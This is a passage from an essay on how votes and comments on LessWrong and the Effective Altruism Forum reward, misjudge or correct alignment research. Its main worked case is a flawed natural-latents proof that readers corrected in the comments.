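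*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (Glenski and Weninger, 2017) reports similar experiments on Reddit, where votes do affect placement. A random early upvote raised the final scores of posts by 11% on average but had no such effect on comments. An early downvote lowered the final scores of posts by 5% and of comments by 37%. These results support the earlier finding that a first upvote can influence later votes on posts, but they contradict the reassuring result about downvotes. Reddit is the closer comparison for LessWrong because of its ranking, although Reddit's audience is much larger and its votes have equal weight. Neither experiment tested whether the crowd's final scores matched the judgement of experts.

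Early votes may also affect which corrections an author notices. A user commenting on LessWrong's FAQ complained that the highest-scoring comments appear first by default, so the earliest good comments keep getting votes while later ones go unread further down the page. This puts a reader who needs three days to check a proof at a disadvantage to one who posts a quick reaction within an hour. The author will be notified of the late comment, but other readers may never see it to confirm or dispute it.

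Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied how authors respond to votes, using about 40 million comments on CNN, Breitbart, the games site IGN and the Korean pop music site Allkpop. They could not assign votes at random, so they paired authors with similar histories whose comments were of similar quality, judged from the text, but where one comment had been well received and the other badly.

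Authors whose comments were poorly received then posted more often, and their later comments were worse. They also became more likely to downvote other people. Authors whose comments were well received did not improve, and authors who received no votes were the most likely to leave. Matching can't rule out every hidden difference between the two groups, so this is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment.

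The comparison with alignment research is also loose. Someone who posts a few lines under a news story has put in much less work than someone who has spent months on a proof, and may care more about winning an argument than being right. LessWrong's posting limits also prevent many heavily downvoted newcomers from responding with a burst of new posts. But the study is still evidence against the idea that downvotes alone will teach people to write better, because authors in all four communities could see that readers disliked a comment, and their next ones were worse on average.

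## How votes favour popular subjects and framings

Even if every reader voted carefully and ignored the existing score, karma would still favour posts on subjects with a larger audience. Two members of the Effective Altruism Forum team made this argument about their own site. Most votes there are upvotes, so a post usually gains karma as more people vote on it, and people rarely vote on posts they can't judge. A post on a subject where everyone has an opinion therefore tends to outscore a specialised one, even if specialists like the specialised post just as much.

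In one imagined example, an author posts about a problem with randomised trials and gets some appreciation and perhaps a few questions. The same author then writes a quick post about the forum's font, and everybody joins in. All ten of the forum's highest-karma posts from 2022 were about the effective altruism community itself, although community posts received less than a third of the year's karma. High karma keeps a post on the front page for longer, where it collects more votes.

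LessWrong runs on the same software, so the mechanism should apply there too, but the figures may not. People on the Effective Altruism Forum work on global health, animal welfare and AI, and they have the community in common. On LessWrong, the subject with the broadest appeal might instead be forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive.

The arithmetic is simple:

karma = readers × share who vote × average points per vote,

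where downvotes count as negative points. Suppose 1,000 people open an essay about AI and politics, and 100 of them vote, 80 up and 20 down. If each vote is worth 1 point, the essay has 60 karma. Another 1,000 people open a proof about AI systems that accept correction, but only ten feel able to vote, and all ten vote up. The proof has 10 karma, despite unanimous approval. Even if all ten cast strong votes worth 5 points each, it would have only 50.

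Voters also cannot record a very large benefit. Even if the proof saved each of those ten readers a month of work, they could give it only one strong vote each. One of the forum's staff made this point in an unfinished draft, and thought the limit did little harm as long as everyone who needed a specialised post saw it, but wrote that in practice such posts often leave the front page too soon.

Some voters try to compensate. One forum user admitted reading mostly community posts because they took less energy, but saved nearly all their upvotes for technical ones. The bias would shrink if many people did this, but judging by the top ten for 2022, too few did.

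### Quick posts that outscore careful ones

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who often publishes on LessWrong, noticed that the more time he spent on a post, the less karma it tended to get. He had recently put about a month of full-time work into two posts on social status, which scored 71 and 36. He then wrote three posts in a few hours each, which scored 57, 60 and 121. He estimated that the quick posts took about a twentieth of the effort and earned somewhat more karma.

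Byrnes explained that a post he works on for a month fills up with dull technical details, whereas one he writes in an afternoon consists of stories, rants and speculation. He thought he could gain karma by, for example, choosing a clickbait title, joining a current controversy or repeating what LessWrong's readers already believe. He could also avoid mentioning AI, because the default ranking puts AI posts at a disadvantage. He thought the kind of rigour academic reviewers like, such as a comprehensive literature review, would lower a post's score.

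Five posts by one author can't establish any of this. One of the two long posts scored lowest, but the other came second, behind a quick post. If effort made no difference, the long posts would rank this low or lower on average in 4 of the 10 possible arrangements. Both long posts were also about social status, which may have interested fewer readers. Byrnes said the result matched his normal expectations, which presumably draw on many more posts, but he gave no figures for those.

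Byrnes recommended basically not caring about karma. He would rather ask whether his former self would have learned a lot from a post, or whether it made real progress on a project he cared about. He was proud of several posts with very low scores. Someone replied that authors do care how many people read their work, and that karma affects this a lot. This objection is stronger for an unaffiliated researcher who hopes a post will attract a collaborator or a grant. Byrnes's approach also requires authors to recognise their own progress, which people without a supervisor may be unsure they can do.

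The same complaint came up in November 2025 at Inkhaven, an event where writers publish a post every day for a month. Ruby, a LessWrong team member, took part and described the experience in *Ruby's Inkhaven Retrospective*. The series Ruby cared about most, on how differences in cognition affect people's reasoning, flopped. Posts written as filler, including some about motorsport, did better. Ruby called this a disappointing discovery about what writers have an incentive to produce.

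The series may have failed for other reasons, though. Ruby wrote everything at about a post a day, with almost no editing. Ruby had explained motorsport many times, but the ideas about cognition were new and unfinished. The daily instalments also repeated one another, and Ruby suspected that a single long post would have worked better. The comparison therefore doesn't show how readers would have received the writing on cognition if Ruby had spent a month revising it.

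Even Ruby, who helps run the site, couldn't always interpret its votes. The event's coaches had told Ruby that some of the writing was strong, but readers seemed to disagree. A post about getting oxygen for a baby drew several strong downvotes, which made Ruby sympathise with people who complain about unexplained downvotes.

One commenter, by contrast, found that more effort generally brought a better reception, although their comments that scored over 100 had taken anywhere from minutes to days. They credited LessWrong's standards, because their posts on Reddit did less well. Another commenter shared Ruby's experience and suspected a selection effect, since what a person can explain in an hour is usually something everyone can understand. This commenter's most popular post had taken a lot of work but was about the death of their mother, which suggests that an accessible subject matters more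 than a short writing time.

One of the coaches wrote an essay about the problem, and a long-standing LessWrong author responded by listing the karma of some of their own posts. Three posts that took a lot of effort had scored 336, 295 and 241, and three others had scored 57, 44 and 2. A low-effort post had scored 163 and a medium-effort one 299. The author had written all three successful high-effort posts for LessWrong readers, but also the one that scored 57. That post made a narrow technical point about genetic fitness, and the author learned from the comments that its central claim was muddled. The score alone could equally have meant that few people cared about the subject.

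Another commenter had first said that their most carefully researched posts were also their most popular. After seeing the list, they acknowledged that its author had written more than ten times as many posts on the site, and that their own sample might be too small. These accounts suggest that careful work can do very well on LessWrong, but they don't show how often it does.

The coach also said that few people cared when she posted a summary of an 83-page report on biosecurity. Later, a major biosecurity funder approached her at an event to say they had read the summary and appreciated not having to read the original. A single reader like that could matter more to an unaffiliated researcher than 100 upvotes.

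A post's score also depends on what else people publish at the time. According to *Metric haven quick stats on how Inkhaven impacted LessWrong*, the number of posts rose from 477 to 749 during Inkhaven, largely because 24 people posted frequently. The median karma of everyone else's posts fell from 16 to 13. The newer posts may have had less time to collect votes, but a researcher who published that month could easily have blamed their own work for a drop caused by the crowded front page.

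### Which subjects gain votes on LessWrong

Some authors publish the same post on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, which lets researchers compare the two groups of voters. Kniejski (2025), in *I modeled how much LW karma crossposts get based on EA karma*, analysed 189 such posts published between 6 March and 29 September 2025. The model predicted each post's LessWrong karma by multiplying its Effective Altruism Forum karma, used as a rough measure of quality, by a different number for each subject.

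| Subject | Posts | LessWrong karma per point of Effective Altruism Forum karma |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and rationality | 20 | 1.61 |
| AI safety: risks and hypothetical scenarios | 71 | 1.50 |
| AI safety: advice, hiring and other practical matters | 31 | 0.97 |
| AI safety: news and facts | 32 | 0.80 |
| Choosing among causes and doing the most good | 24 | 0.42 |
| Other causes, mostly animal welfare and biosecurity | 11 | 0.34 |

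The model predicts that a post about AI risk with 40 karma on the Effective Altruism Forum will have 60 on LessWrong, while a news post with 40 karma on the Forum will have 32. LessWrong voters clearly favoured AI safety and rationality over animal welfare. This is reassuring for alignment researchers in general, but it doesn't show which kinds of alignment research do well. Kniejski put every AI safety post that was neither news nor practical into the category for risks and scenarios, so a technical result and a short story about an AI takeover could both fall into it.

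A few popular posts also influence the estimates heavily. The model has no intercept, meaning that it assumes a post with no karma on one site will have none on the other. For each subject, it then estimates

coefficient = Σ(E × L) ÷ Σ(E²),

where E is a post's karma on the Effective Altruism Forum and L is its karma on LessWrong. This is an average of the ratios L/E in which each post's weight is the square of E. One announcement of a video about an AI scenario had 243 karma on the Effective Altruism Forum and 54 on LessWrong. It has about 37 times as much weight as a post with 40 karma on the Effective Altruism Forum, and Kniejski identified it as an outlier that lowered the estimate for news.

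The model accounts for about 59% of the variation in LessWrong karma, but Kniejski warned that this figure means little for a model without an intercept. The data is also limited to posts that authors chose to publish on both sites. A dense proof written only for alignment researchers may never appear on the Effective Altruism Forum, so the data could be missing the posts of most interest here.

### Shah's "viewpoint X"

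Voters can also favour a way of thinking about a subject, which is a more serious problem for someone with an unusual approach. Rohin Shah, then a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, described this in 2019. He found that people on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum largely shared a set of assumptions. He first associated these with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for theoretical work on alignment, but called them "viewpoint X" because MIRI's name didn't quite fit.

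Shah didn't define viewpoint X precisely, but he associated five features with it:

- a strong focus on extremely superintelligent systems
- a strong focus on utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome according to how much an agent prefers it
- a demand that each idea connect by logical steps to a complete solution to AI safety
- an emphasis on exact precision over robustness to errors
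- a security mindset, or the habit of looking for ways a system could fail under attack

Shah disagreed most with the emphasis on exact precision and explicit utility functions, and thought the other features reasonable in moderation.

Shah said he saw the pattern in votes, posts and replies. His example from the votes was his series of posts on how AI systems might learn human values. He wrote the third chapter to present his actual view, and the first two to help people with viewpoint X understand why someone might hold his view. The third chapter got fewer upvotes than most of the first two, and so did some posts in the first chapter about what happens when a designer specifies the wrong goal. Readers often drop out of a long series, which could explain the third chapter's votes but less easily those of the posts in the first. Shah also looked at about 20 recent posts on the Alignment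 Forum and, leaving out newsletters and a retrospective, classified them all as coming from viewpoint X. He couldn't remember any comments from outside it.

This was Shah's own classification of other people's work, and he disagreed with the view he was counting. His correspondent pointed out that many MIRI researchers seemed to have abandoned the demand for a complete chain of reasoning, or said they had never made it. Shah replied that he couldn't tell whether this affected their votes, because he couldn't see who had voted.

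The lack of people who thought as he did discouraged him more than any particular assumption. He expected that criticism based on precision would probably not help him, but he would feel obliged to answer it. He could discuss his ideas with colleagues in Berkeley who shared or at least understood his approach. An unaffiliated researcher might mistake a low score, or a series of objections from one school of thought, for the whole field's opinion of the work.

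Viewpoint X may no longer describe the forums. Byrnes's later advice on gaining karma included joining the argument between admirers and critics of Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and co-founded MIRI. If both sides attract votes, readers may now be rewarding the controversy as much as either view. Neel Nanda, who researches trained models, has also had several popular posts. An author can therefore do well on LessWrong without being known for abstract theory about utility functions, although Nanda already had a large reputation.

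Recent scores don't show whether voters prefer some approaches to alignment over others. Kniejski's model shows that LessWrong voters liked posts about AI risk in 2025, and an interest in extremely capable systems may be part of the reason. But the model doesn't separate posts that rely on utility functions from posts about experiments. The high-scoring posts that writers discussed in late 2025 included one about bad vibes from other people and one about how cover-ups go wrong. Neither reveals much about competing approaches to alignment. Someone would need to repeat Shah's count on recent alignment posts, preferably with several people classifying them independently and without seeing the scores. The count would show which views were common, but researchers would still have to compare posts of similar quality to find out whether voters preferred those views.

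### High scores and low scores

One user of the Effective Altruism Forum argued that this does less harm than it seems to. In their view, high karma is a good sign of quality, but low karma isn't a good sign of poor quality, because a post may be too technical for most readers or few people may have seen it. High karma also helps ordinary readers find posts they will understand. Another user mostly agreed, but thought that some of the best posts get quite a lot of karma and still miss the top because they are long, rigorous and specialised.

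*Karma Police* (Young, 2022) compared karma with the results of the Effective Altruism Forum's Decade Review, in which users scored older posts from −9 to +9. The correlation between a post's rank in the review and its rank by karma, adjusted for the forum's growth, was 0.47, where 1 would be perfect agreement. More than half of the top 150 posts in the review were missing from the top 371 by karma. Young gave each missing post a karma rank of 1,000, so the exact correlation depends partly on that arbitrary number. The missing posts are still good evidence that karma undervalued some posts, at least by the standards of the people who voted in the review.

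The evidence on false positives is weaker. Fewer than 75 of the 371 posts with the most karma, or about a fifth, were in the review's top 150, but at most 150 could have been, and a post can miss the top 150 without being poor. The review's voters also came from the community that had awarded the karma, so a popular but mistaken post could rank highly in both. On LessWrong, *2019 review voting results* reported little correlation between karma and review votes in either of the first two annual reviews.

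Grilo (2022), in *What is the relationship between impact and EA Forum karma?*, compared the karma of eight posts with another researcher's estimates of their value. The correlation was about 0.4, but chance alone would produce one at least that strong more than a quarter of the time. All eight posts had won a prize, so the sample lacked the poor posts needed to check for false positives. Grilo called the model's predictions of karma from value quite poor. It predicted about 67 karma for both a thoughtful comment and a good blog post, although the value scale rated the blog post ten times as valuable.

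In a comment on Grilo's post, Brad West suggested that posts about unfamiliar ideas get fewer votes because they take more effort to read and people feel the posts aren't meant for them. Evan Gaensbauer added that someone who works on a cause few others prioritise should expect the posts they value most to score below average. An alignment researcher with an unusual agenda is in much the same position, so a score of 8 karma on a post is little reason to abandon the agenda.

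High karma does not mean that a technical result is correct. The user who defended karma conceded that most readers lack the expertise to judge a specialised post, and that a post can be interesting, accessible and wrong. The argument about false positives is therefore most convincing when "good" means worth reading.

### Whether authors change their research to suit votes

The Effective Altruism Forum's staff worried that authors would gradually come to value whatever earned karma. The author who wrote about randomised trials might take the success of the post about fonts as a sign of what the community considers important, and might start to agree. Thousands of people could each change their views slightly this way. The staff offered this as a plausible story and had no data on what authors did.

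Young tried to estimate the effect in a model of how much money a better ranking system could redirect to good causes. The model assumed that the ranking had between a 1% and a 50% effect on whether people wrote useful articles outside their own field and finished them in time. This range was Young's guess, and its width shows how little anyone knew about how authors respond. The model's result was very sensitive to this assumption.

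The evidence that authors change how they present their ideas is stronger. The long-standing LessWrong author with three successful high-effort posts had asked what version of each idea the site's readers would find most interesting. Shah wrote two chapters partly to prepare people for a third that he expected them to resist. These changes may well have helped readers understand the work, and neither author dropped an idea to please them. Some authors respond to the ranking itself. Young reported that people tried to keep the community label off their posts after the Effective Altruism Forum began ranking community posts lower.

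Several authors said they resisted the incentive to change their subjects. Byrnes continued his month-long projects because they advanced his research. The commenter whose most popular post was about their mother's death said that readers would reward them for writing slop, but that they had chosen to aim for something other than upvotes. This commenter had met people who said that one of the less popular posts had changed their lives. But this kind of testimony is most likely to come from people who still write difficult posts after years of low scores, because those who switched to easier subjects or gave up are less likely to be in the discussion. An author on the Effective Altruism Forum knew many strong thinkers who had quickly stopped writing anywhere after people ignored their work.

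The number of AI posts on LessWrong kept growing after the default ranking began to favour Rationality and World Modeling. This is rough evidence against the idea that authors choose their subjects mainly for exposure, which should have led some to move away from AI. But public interest in AI was rising so quickly that it could have hidden a real effect of the ranking on what authors wrote about. To detect such an effect, a researcher would have to follow individual authors and see whether those who lost the most exposure changed subject more often than the rest.

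## What comments correct and what they leave unchecked

Unlike a vote, a comment can show an author which step of a proof fails. But in a LessWrong discussion about reviewing alignment research, one participant said that, compared with academic peer review, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum had many judgements of importance but few checks of details.

Rohin Shah said in the same discussion that he would usually find comments on details useful, but he expected reviewers to repeat familiar disagreements about whether a line of research could ever help. By his account, academic reviewers quickly confirm that a paper says something new about a problem the field already cares about, then spend most of the review on details. Alignment researchers can't judge importance so easily, because they disagree about which problems matter. Shah thought their papers often made undisputed technical claims,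 while people argued about whether the work was progress at all.

Shah also doubted that typical commenters knew enough machine learning to judge the details of a technical paper. Someone replied that a reviewer doesn't have to be more competent than the author, only likely to make different mistakes. Shah accepted this but still didn't expect reviewers to catch the problems. These were impressions, and nobody had counted comments. When Shah looked back over about six months, he found that he had written several technical reviews as comments, which is slight evidence against the claim.

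### A false theorem about natural latents

One of the best-documented corrections concerns a proof by John Wentworth, who wrote the guide to independent research, and his collaborator David Lorell. They study latent variables, quantities that explain why observable things occur together. For example, the temperature of a room affects whether a mirror fogs up and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who knows the temperature learns almost nothing more about the person's skin by looking at the mirror. Someone who has looked at either the mirror or the skin learns almost nothing more about the temperature by looking at the other. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable that meets these conditions a natural latent.

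On 21 August 2025, Wentworth and Lorell published *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*, which claimed to prove a theorem about replacing a latent with a copy drawn from only one of the observables. In the example, this means looking at the mirror and picking a temperature at random from those it makes likely. The original latent has an error for each observable, which measures how much the other observable would tell us about the latent beyond what the first reveals. According to the theorem, the copy has no error for the mirror, and its error for the skin is at most nine times the larger of the two original errors.

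They measured these errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which does not obey the triangle inequality. The proof tried to get around this in three steps:

1. Mix the latent with a constant that carries no information. This shrinks all the errors by the same factor, so a bound that holds for tiny errors holds for all of them.
2. For tiny errors, replace the divergence with an approximation, D(P, Q) ≈ 2 Σ(√P − √Q)². The square root of that sum is an ordinary straight-line distance, so it does obey the triangle inequality.
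3. Get from the first distribution to the last in three moves of limited length. The whole journey is at most three times that length, and squaring it gives the factor of nine.

The second step fails because the approximation is good only when the ratio of P to Q is close to 1 for every outcome, and the first step doesn't bring those ratios any closer to 1. Suppose an outcome has probability 0.4*z* under P and 0.1*z* under Q, where *z* is the shrinking factor. The outcome is four times as likely under P however small *z* becomes. The true divergence approaches 0.25*z* while the approximation gives 0.20*z*, so the approximation stays about a fifth too low. If the outcome is a thousand times as likely under P, the true divergence is more than three times the approximation.

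Jeremy Gillen pointed this out in a comment in mid-October, about eight weeks after publication. He and Alfred Harwood, who later identified him as the comment's author, had been working through the proof for a project at Dovetail, a research group. Gillen named the faulty step, gave a small example and linked to code for a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold.

One of the authors promised to spend the day on the problem and posted updates under the comment. This author was sceptical at first, because the proof multiplies the troublesome term by a probability that also shrinks to zero. The authors had seen similar counterexamples but had put them down to numerical error. After going through the code they became convinced, and then found that the error could grow without limit. They were soon more than 80% sure that the flaw was fatal to a large part of their theory.

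*Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (Lorell, 31 October 2025) credits Gillen and Harwood with showing that the first proof was wrong. It offers a replacement proof that uses a different measure of error, whose square root does obey the triangle inequality.

The comment clearly passes four of the five tests for a useful correction. It reached the authors, came from competent people, gave them something specific to check and proved right. It did less well on the fifth, timing. The day after the first post, Wentworth and Lorell had already published *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which used the false result to settle a question that had held them up for about four months. They cited the new theorem on 4 September in *Natural Latents*, a post introducing a new paper. Still, they had expected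 to base nearly all their later work on it, so the correction probably saved them a lot of wasted effort.

The correction also took much more effort than most readers would make. Harwood and Gillen (2026), in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, reported spending about 20 hours on the proof before they found the flaw, and several more days verifying it. One of them spent a full day looking for a bug in his own code. They had planned to try for a cash bounty on the larger theorem, but Wentworth and Lorell announced their proof just before Harwood and Gillen started. The Advanced Research + Invention Agency, a British government funder, paid for Harwood's contribution. So a public comment can overturn a result, but an unknown author who posts a proof can't expect two people to spend a week checking it.

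### Praise and suspicion before the error came out

The larger theorem was about deterministic latents. A latent is deterministic if either observable alone nearly determines its value. Whether it is cold enough for a mirror to fog is deterministic, but the exact temperature is not, because a fogged mirror is compatible with many temperatures. Wentworth and Lorell claimed that whenever a natural latent exists, a deterministic one with comparable error exists too.

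The post got 127 karma and several congratulations. One reader had begun to worry that this line of research was stuck, and took the proof as evidence that deeper progress was possible. That judgement of the proof's importance depended on a detail that turned out to be false. Another reader wrote a clear summary for a friend after reading only the introductory recap.

A third reader had studied the proof closely enough to try replacing its second half with something simpler. But the error was in the resampling result, which the proof took from the previous day's post. One of the authors told this reader that the resampling step was essential. Readers who check a proof often take its cited results for granted, and splitting a theorem across several posts makes this easier.

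Gillen had nearly raised the problem much earlier. Within weeks of the first post, he commented that the step that shrinks the errors felt like magic and that he was suspicious of it, and he asked how the authors had thought of it. Wentworth agreed that it was a powerful technique and described how he had found it, but didn't re-examine whether it worked with the next step. Gillen later proved his suspicion right, but his comment didn't give the authors anything specific to check.

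The original post also included a numerical search for bad cases. The worst cases it found suggested that the true factor was about 8, just below the 9 in the theorem, but in fact no finite factor works. A commenter on Lorell's replacement proof did a quick check by having a language model write code to look for counterexamples. They found none and warned others that they hadn't read the code. A counterexample could have refuted the proof, but the earlier search shows why finding none was only weak evidence for it.

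A reader commenting on the replacement proof objected to people who wish the Kullback–Leibler divergence were symmetric, meaning that D(P, Q) would equal D(Q, P). Lorell's proof relied on the triangle inequality, which is a separate property. Someone in the exchange admitted to having no idea what the divergence was being used for, and another reader explained why it had been a reasonable choice. The objection reached Lorell promptly and may be good general advice, but it didn't identify anything in the proof that he should change.

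A more useful comment suggested that the first theorem failed because the divergence gives little weight to outcomes that are rare under the original distribution, even if resampling makes them common. The replacement measure penalises discrepancies in both directions. The comment gave the authors a plausible reason why one measure worked and the other didn't, though it didn't correct the new proof.

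### Counterexamples to two later ideas

In January 2026, Gillen and Harwood were the ones being corrected. They had failed to repair the larger theorem but still thought it was true. In their numerical tests, the best deterministic latent had at most about 1.82 times the error of the best natural latent of any kind.

One of their strategies started from three deterministic latents that exist for any two observables X and Y. The first is a constant, and its error is the information that X and Y share. The second is a copy of X, and its error is the uncertainty that remains about X once Y is known. The third is a copy of Y, with the corresponding error. Let *M* be the smallest of the three errors. The theorem would follow if every natural latent had an error of at least *M*/*n* for some fixed *n*.

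A commenter gave a counterexample. Let X and Y be random strings of 2*k* bits, with the same first *k* bits and independent bits after that. The shared bits are a perfect natural latent, with an error of zero. But X and Y share *k* bits of information, and each has *k* bits that can't be determined from the other, so *M* is *k* and the error would have to be at least *k*/*n*. Harwood accepted the point.

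The example doesn't refute the theorem, because the shared bits are a deterministic latent. It also doesn't rule out the strategy when X and Y each have only two possible values. Gillen and Harwood had already failed to make the strategy work, so it is hard to tell how much time the comment saved. But the comment was specific and easy to verify, and it gave them a good reason to stop trying to prove the general case this way.

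Lorell published a new proof of the larger theorem in August 2026, a year after the first attempt. He had used language models to write it in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step. The proof guaranteed a factor of 1,771, which readers later reduced to 96. One reader worried that the models might have proved something other than the intended statement. Another, who had independently formalised the same theorem before the post appeared, confirmed that the new proof also established that version. So readers were willing to check details even though a computer had already verified the steps.

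Under the same post, a reader hoped for a stronger theorem, in which the deterministic latent explains at least as much of the connection between X and Y as the original latent did. Someone else said the subject was above their head but posted a counterexample from Claude, Anthropic's language model. In it, two coin flips usually agree, and a latent copies the first flip with probability λ and otherwise records nothing. Any deterministic latent that explains as much has at least 1/λ times the original's redundancy error, or 100 times if λ is 0.01. The first reader agreed that the stronger theorem was false and described looking at a weaker version.

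The person who posted this counterexample could not vouch for it, which would normally be a good reason to ignore a comment. This one was still useful because the recipient knew enough to check it.

These cases all come from one small area of mathematics, where authors state exact claims that a single example can refute. People also tend to announce the errors they find, so the errors missing from the record are mostly those nobody noticed. So the cases can't be used to estimate how many wrong results remain uncorrected on the forums.

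### A retraction that commenters later questioned

Corrections are harder to judge when a post recommends a strategy. *[RETRACTED] It's time for EA leadership to pull the short-timelines fire alarm* (2022) urged leaders of the effective altruism movement to respond urgently to the possibility that human-level AI would arrive soon. Commenters disagreed, and one explained at some length why they expected human-level AI to take longer. The author then retracted the post, called it rash and apologised. They stood by their estimate of how likely roughly human-level AI was, but no longer thought that raising an alarm would produce the careful, coordinated effort they wanted.

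It is unclear which comments, if any, changed the author's mind, or whether the change was an improvement. About three years later, a commenter wrote that the post had been right, the objections had been wrong, and people who bet against it had lost. Another noted that AI systems had met the bet's conditions on benchmarks and mathematics but not its two "real world" conditions. Even if the forecast was good, raising the alarm might not have helped. The objections arrived in time for the author to act, but they may still fail the last of the five tests, and no counterexample can decide the matter.

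### The dispute over dismissive comments

Some LessWrong users think quick criticism drives authors away. One of them, Lionhearted, complained about low-effort criticism of posts that had taken a lot of work. A supporter argued that even accurate criticism feels like a punishment, so readers who correct a few mistakes may cause the author to stop writing. The same person thought nerds look down on low-effort praise but accept low-effort criticism, which makes the easy responses mostly negative even when a post is mostly good.

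Opponents replied that effort doesn't make a post right. If a one-line comment shows that a long, carefully referenced analysis is wrong, the commenter has helped readers. One person added that muddled thinking is harder to notice in a post that looks thorough, so discouraging criticism of such posts would be especially dangerous.

The supporters gave a good answer. They said few long posts are so obviously wrong that one line can refute them. More often, they thought, a commenter wrongly believes they have spotted an obvious mistake. The main defender of short criticism responded with links to seven brief refutations. These show that a brief comment can refute a post, but not how often short dismissals are right.

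Authors react differently to criticism. One who had written long posts preferred quick criticism to no response, and would be annoyed mainly by objections that the post had already answered. Another found the many critical comments from a user called Said unpleasant and draining, even though the discussions were often fruitful. mesaoptimizer, a LessWrong user, read the same comments, thought that some looked cooperative, and suspected that the author had felt their standing in the community was under threat. An unaffiliated researcher who depends on that standing for grants or collaborators has more reason to feel threatened.

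Outsiders can also mistake friendly criticism for an attack. Lionhearted's two examples came from comments on a post by Raemon, a member of the LessWrong team. Raemon explained that he had asked one commenter to copy her criticism from Facebook, and the other was his roommate. Someone pointed out that a newcomer couldn't know this and might reasonably conclude the site was hostile. Raemon suggested that commenters say when they haven't read the whole post or aren't sure they have understood it.

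mesaoptimizer thought that technical alignment posts largely avoided the problem. They had seen Wentworth and Steven Byrnes write very good counterarguments there, with little drama or resistance from the authors. This is one user's impression, but it fits the natural latents case, in which Gillen apologised for bringing bad news and the authors thanked him.

The complaint about quick dismissals is most convincing when they concern importance. "This will never scale" takes a few seconds to write and may leave an author without a supervisor doubting months of work, with no way to test the claim. The complaint is weaker when a short comment corrects a detail. The three probabilities that refute the false lemma about training steps fit on one line, and the author would gain nothing if the commenter spent another hour making the comment look more respectful of the work. Authors need such corrections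 before they build on the mistake, and a rule requiring visible effort would delay some of them.

Another complaint is that comment threads seldom change important beliefs. One alignment researcher wrote that people often seem to be defending their intelligence and giving new reasons for what they already thought. Another, who preferred private conversations in person, replied that this was no surprise, because a few comments are unlikely to change the mind of someone who has studied a subject for years.

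About a year later the first researcher rejected this explanation and instead blamed people's wish to avoid looking wrong in public. They pointed out that they had changed their own mind quickly several times. In early 2022, another researcher challenged a view of alignment that the first had formed over four years, and the first abandoned it within about two weeks. Most of that exchange took place in comments on shared documents, so written comments can change important beliefs. This is one person's testimony, and they may be unusually willing to change their mind.

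Public arguments may also help people who only read them, though that is less help to a researcher whose own post is under discussion. A participant in the discussion about reviewing thought that a series of published dialogues involving the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had changed the views of many readers but not of the people arguing.

### When comments conflict

When two commenters disagree about a detail, the author can often check it with a calculation. While checking Gillen and Harwood's counterexamples, one participant in the thread asked for the code behind a reported ratio of more than 9.77, because they had got about 3.4 from the same numbers. Both calculations were right, but one divided the new error by the largest of the original errors and the other divided it by their sum. An author who asked for the code would have learned more than one who trusted the more experienced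 person.

Conflicts about importance are harder to resolve. Shah guessed that he had spent around six months in total debating basic disagreements in alignment, and thought the main difficulty was finding approaches that would make progress. An unaffiliated researcher is unlikely to settle these conflicts in a comment thread. Asking each critic which assumption they reject, and whether they would still object if it were true, is more practical. A critic who thinks mathematical theories of agents are useless may have nothing more to say about a particular theorem. But the author should take it much more seriously if a critic who shares their assumptions thinks the project is pointless.

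Votes can help an author decide which comments to reread. One participant in the dispute over quick criticism said that if others upvoted an objection he had dismissed, he would look at it again and perhaps ask someone to explain it. That is sensible, but the top-voted comment isn't necessarily the most competent, because few voters will have spent 20 hours on the proof.

Under the retracted post about the fire alarm, one commenter shared a layman's impression that progress had been faster than expected, and predicted that a new survey of AI researchers would give an earlier median date for human-level AI. A later reply, from someone who had upvoted the comment, said that readers had heavily upvoted it and that it had turned out mostly wrong. In the natural latents thread, before the error became known, Gillen's comment doubting the faulty proof had 6 karma and Wentworth's reply had 8.

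## Why technical posts often get no reply

Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found the error in the natural latents proof because they were working through it for their own project. Few authors have readers with such a good reason to check their work, and some get no reply.

### How many posts get no comments

Nobody seems to have counted how many posts on the AI Alignment Forum go unanswered. According to its FAQ, researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments by the forum's third year. That averages about 4.5 comments per post, but a few long arguments could account for most of the comments.

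In a rough count of 50 consecutive posts in LessWrong's archive from 2 to 6 January 2026, 11 still had no comments by June. Judging by their titles, 12 of the 50 were technical posts about AI, such as experiments, proposed methods and explanations of how models work. The archive doesn't mark which posts also appeared on the Alignment Forum.

| | Technical posts on AI | Other posts |
|---|---|---|
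| Number of posts | 12 | 38 |
| Posts with no comments | 2 (17%) | 9 (24%) |
| Median comments | 4 | 5 |
| Mean comments, to the nearest whole number | 5 | 13 |
| Most comments on one post | 16 | 153 |

In this sample, technical posts were no more likely than others to go unanswered. The numbers are small, and counting one borderline post without comments as technical would raise the share of technical posts without comments from 17% to 23%. The other group also includes a hiring notice and a training programme announcement, which readers have little reason to reply to.

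The clearer difference is in long discussions. The 12 technical posts received 63 comments in total, while a single essay about dating by John Wentworth received 61 comments and had 12 karma. Posts with almost the same karma can also get very different numbers of comments. Among LessWrong posts from January 2026, Jacob Hilton's technical post about very small uninterpreted models had 181 karma and 7 comments, while an announcement of a new constitution for Anthropic's model Claude had 176 karma and 47 comments.

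Every post in the sample with more than 36 karma had at least one comment, so the posts without comments were mostly ones that few people had upvoted. Outside the sample, though, a December 2022 post by Neel Nanda is listed on LessWrong's page for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, with 108 karma and no comments. Lesser-known authors may get few votes and no comments. Roland Pihlakas's research agenda for training aligned AI systems, published on 28 December 2025, has 14 karma and no comments in LessWrong's archive.

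Counts like these probably overstate how much feedback authors get, because they include authors' own replies. Four comments might be two remarks from readers and two replies thanking them. A 2009 analysis of the scientific journal PLOS ONE, cited in a post on PLOS's blog, found that authors had written 40% of the comments on its papers.

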